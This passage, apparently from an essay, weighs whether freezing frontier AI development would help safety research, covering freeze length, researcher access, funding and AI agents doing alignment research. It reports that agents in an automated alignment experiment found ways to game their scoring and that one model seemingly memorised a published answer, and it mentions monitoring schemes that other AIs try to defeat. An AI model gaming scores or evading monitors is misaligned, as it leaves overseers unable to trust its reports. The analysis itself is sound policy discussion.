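| Share that carries over | Known after a year, with yearly releases | Known after a three-year freeze | Known after a year with the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 89% | 59% |
| 50% | 67% | 92% | 73% |
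| 80% | 83% | 96% | 88% |

Researchers learn far more about the frozen model than they would without a freeze, especially when little knowledge carries over from one model to the next. In that sense, the problem was that researchers shifted their attention away from older models. But most of the advantage disappears when the successor arrives. A year after the freeze, researchers know only 3 to 6 percentage points more than they would have without it.

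A freeze would be more useful in the long run if it produced a better research method than if it produced only a very thorough description of a single model. If half of the findings carry over to each new model, and a new tool lets researchers uncover three quarters of what they don't yet know each year instead of half, they will know about 86% of every later model after a year, up from 67%.

The freeze could also let governments act on researchers' findings before development resumes. If researchers know 92% of what they can find out about a model, including a dangerous flaw in how developers train it, governments can insist on a fix before anyone trains the successor. Much of this benefit would disappear if the freeze ended on a fixed date regardless of what researchers had found.

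The example assumes that every finding is equally important and equally easy to reach, which overstates the value of the later years. It also assumes that the successor is an ordinary step forward. Belrose points out that most proposals for a pause wouldn't stop work on better chips. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years, and at that rate it would grow sixteenfold in a decade. If companies could use all of that growth as soon as a freeze ended, the next model might be very different from the last, so less of the earlier research would carry over, and researchers might have much less than a year to study the new model.

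A commenter on *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, raises the same problem and suggests limiting chip production and research during a full stop. Kokotajlo's own plan allows new data centres but has governments destroy them if the agreement breaks down.

### Length, access, money and expectations

In the example, researchers learn most in the first few years. When half of the findings carry over, they know 92% after three years and 98% after five, so another five years would add little without new tools. They would therefore abandon models too early under yearly releases but exhaust them if they stayed for five years, so both explanations can be correct at different times.

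A freeze can easily be too short. Six months is only about six weeks longer than the twenty weeks NeurIPS takes to review a paper. Alexander writes that most people in the 2023 debate thought companies would need more than six months to prepare before training their next big model anyway, so a six-month pause might not delay it.

People's expectations about a freeze could matter as much as its length. A six-month freeze renewed nine times would last as long as a five-year freeze announced at the start. But researchers would spend all five years thinking that a new model might be six months away. They would be reluctant to start long projects, and companies would keep teams ready to resume training.

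Governments would lift an open-ended freeze only when they were convinced that the next step was safe. One LessWrong commenter expects such a freeze to draw huge numbers of people into safety research, since anyone who made the systems safe would unlock a lot of economic value. But companies would also profit from persuading governments that an unsafe system was safe, so outside researchers with no stake in the result would have to check the companies' claims.

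A freeze would help researchers learn more about the best models only if they had access to them. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by a staff member of the evaluation group METR, points out that when a company secures its weights against theft, it also shuts out AI researchers. If a hundred people would need one year to uncover half of what is unknown about a model, a company team of ten would need ten years. In that case, most of a long freeze would pass before researchers came close to learning all they could about the frontier models, because so few people could study them.

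Wider access has its own risks. Developers can't recall open weights, and a commenter on *AI 2040* worries that newly published techniques could make existing open-weight models dangerously capable. That would defeat the freeze. The METR post treats outside auditing as a more limited alternative to full openness, and especially favors evaluators who work inside the companies. A few dozen of these evaluators could check a company's claims but couldn't replace a whole field of researchers.

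A freeze might frighten investors away from AI, and safety researchers could lose their jobs along with other AI workers. In the example, half as many researchers would need twice as long to reach the same point. But Kokotajlo guesses that even if progress stopped completely, over the next twenty years existing models would change the world about as much as the internet did, because people have hardly begun to explore what these models can do. If he is right, companies would still have plenty of revenue, though they might prefer to spend it on new products rather than safety research.

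### AI agents as researchers

All these estimates assume that people do the research. Kokotajlo thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers to solve alignment. He is more hopeful about a huge number of AIs doing the research, each as good as a human expert and much faster, provided they are honest. Current models fall short of this, but they can already do some alignment research.

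Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment in which the task was to use a weak model to train a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it reaches its full ability. According to The Decoder, two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, with a shared forum and only vague instructions, reached 0.97 in five more days.

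The agents had about three times as many working days as the people, but that alone doesn't explain such a large gap. The result still needs caution, because researchers who optimise a score can learn much more about the score than about the problem. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) notes that the agents also discovered ways to game the scoring, and The Decoder reports that the improvement vanished in production.

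A second experiment, published in August, addressed part of this concern. Anthropic had Claude agents train models to reduce common alignment failures, such as deception and flattery, as measured by public benchmarks. The agents' best method against deception also worked in a separate test with longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times larger, and it beat ideas from experienced researchers. This is encouraging evidence that AI agents can find methods that transfer, at least when they can measure their progress on a benchmark.

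Interpretability has fewer reliable scores. An agent can quickly test whether switching off a component changes an answer, but someone still has to judge whether the explanation is right. The agent may also have memorised the published answer for a well-known circuit, as Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to have done at least once.

If agents became good at this work, they could speed up research during a freeze. With ten times as much effective effort, researchers would learn in about five weeks what would otherwise take a year. Within the first year, they could find nearly everything that current tools can reveal. Progress in a longer freeze would then depend almost entirely on new tools, which agents might also invent. In this case, a fast decline in discoveries would be a sign of success, because researchers would have found in months what might have taken a decade.

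A freeze would give people time to check research done by AIs, which they may otherwise be unable to keep up with. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* predicts that human understanding will at some point limit the pace of research, because companies would have to hold back the AIs doing it until people had checked their work. The checks matter because these AIs might be misaligned. Kokotajlo would also have several AIs from different companies monitor every agent while other AIs try to defeat the monitoring, which would take time too.

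A freeze would also stop the agents from becoming more capable, although companies could run more copies and give them better software. Without a freeze, each new generation would do safety research faster but would also speed up the development of its successors. Supporters of a late freeze want to stop when the agents are very useful as researchers and people can still control them. If no such point exists, waiting for it would be a serious mistake.

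### Gains that don't require a freeze

Some of these benefits are available now. Conferences could protect authors from unnecessary requests to test newer models, and funders could pay people to stay with an older one. Companies could give outside researchers access to retired models and let independent experts investigate incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic ran its experiments with AI researchers while development continued.

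Governments could require companies to spend more on safety without stopping them from training better models. thezvi likes the idea of requiring a minimum share of computing power for alignment and safety work, but expects companies and regulators to disagree about what counts. Such a minimum would increase the effort put into safety research, but researchers would still have to keep up with new models.

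Hammond proposes a way to gain some of that time without a full freeze. AI companies would form a consortium with limited exemptions from competition law, which could pay for outside testing and enforce coordinated delays. The companies could agree, for example, to wait six months after finishing one model before training a more capable one. Their own researchers could start work on the finished model immediately, but outsiders would gain very little unless the companies gave them access during those six months.
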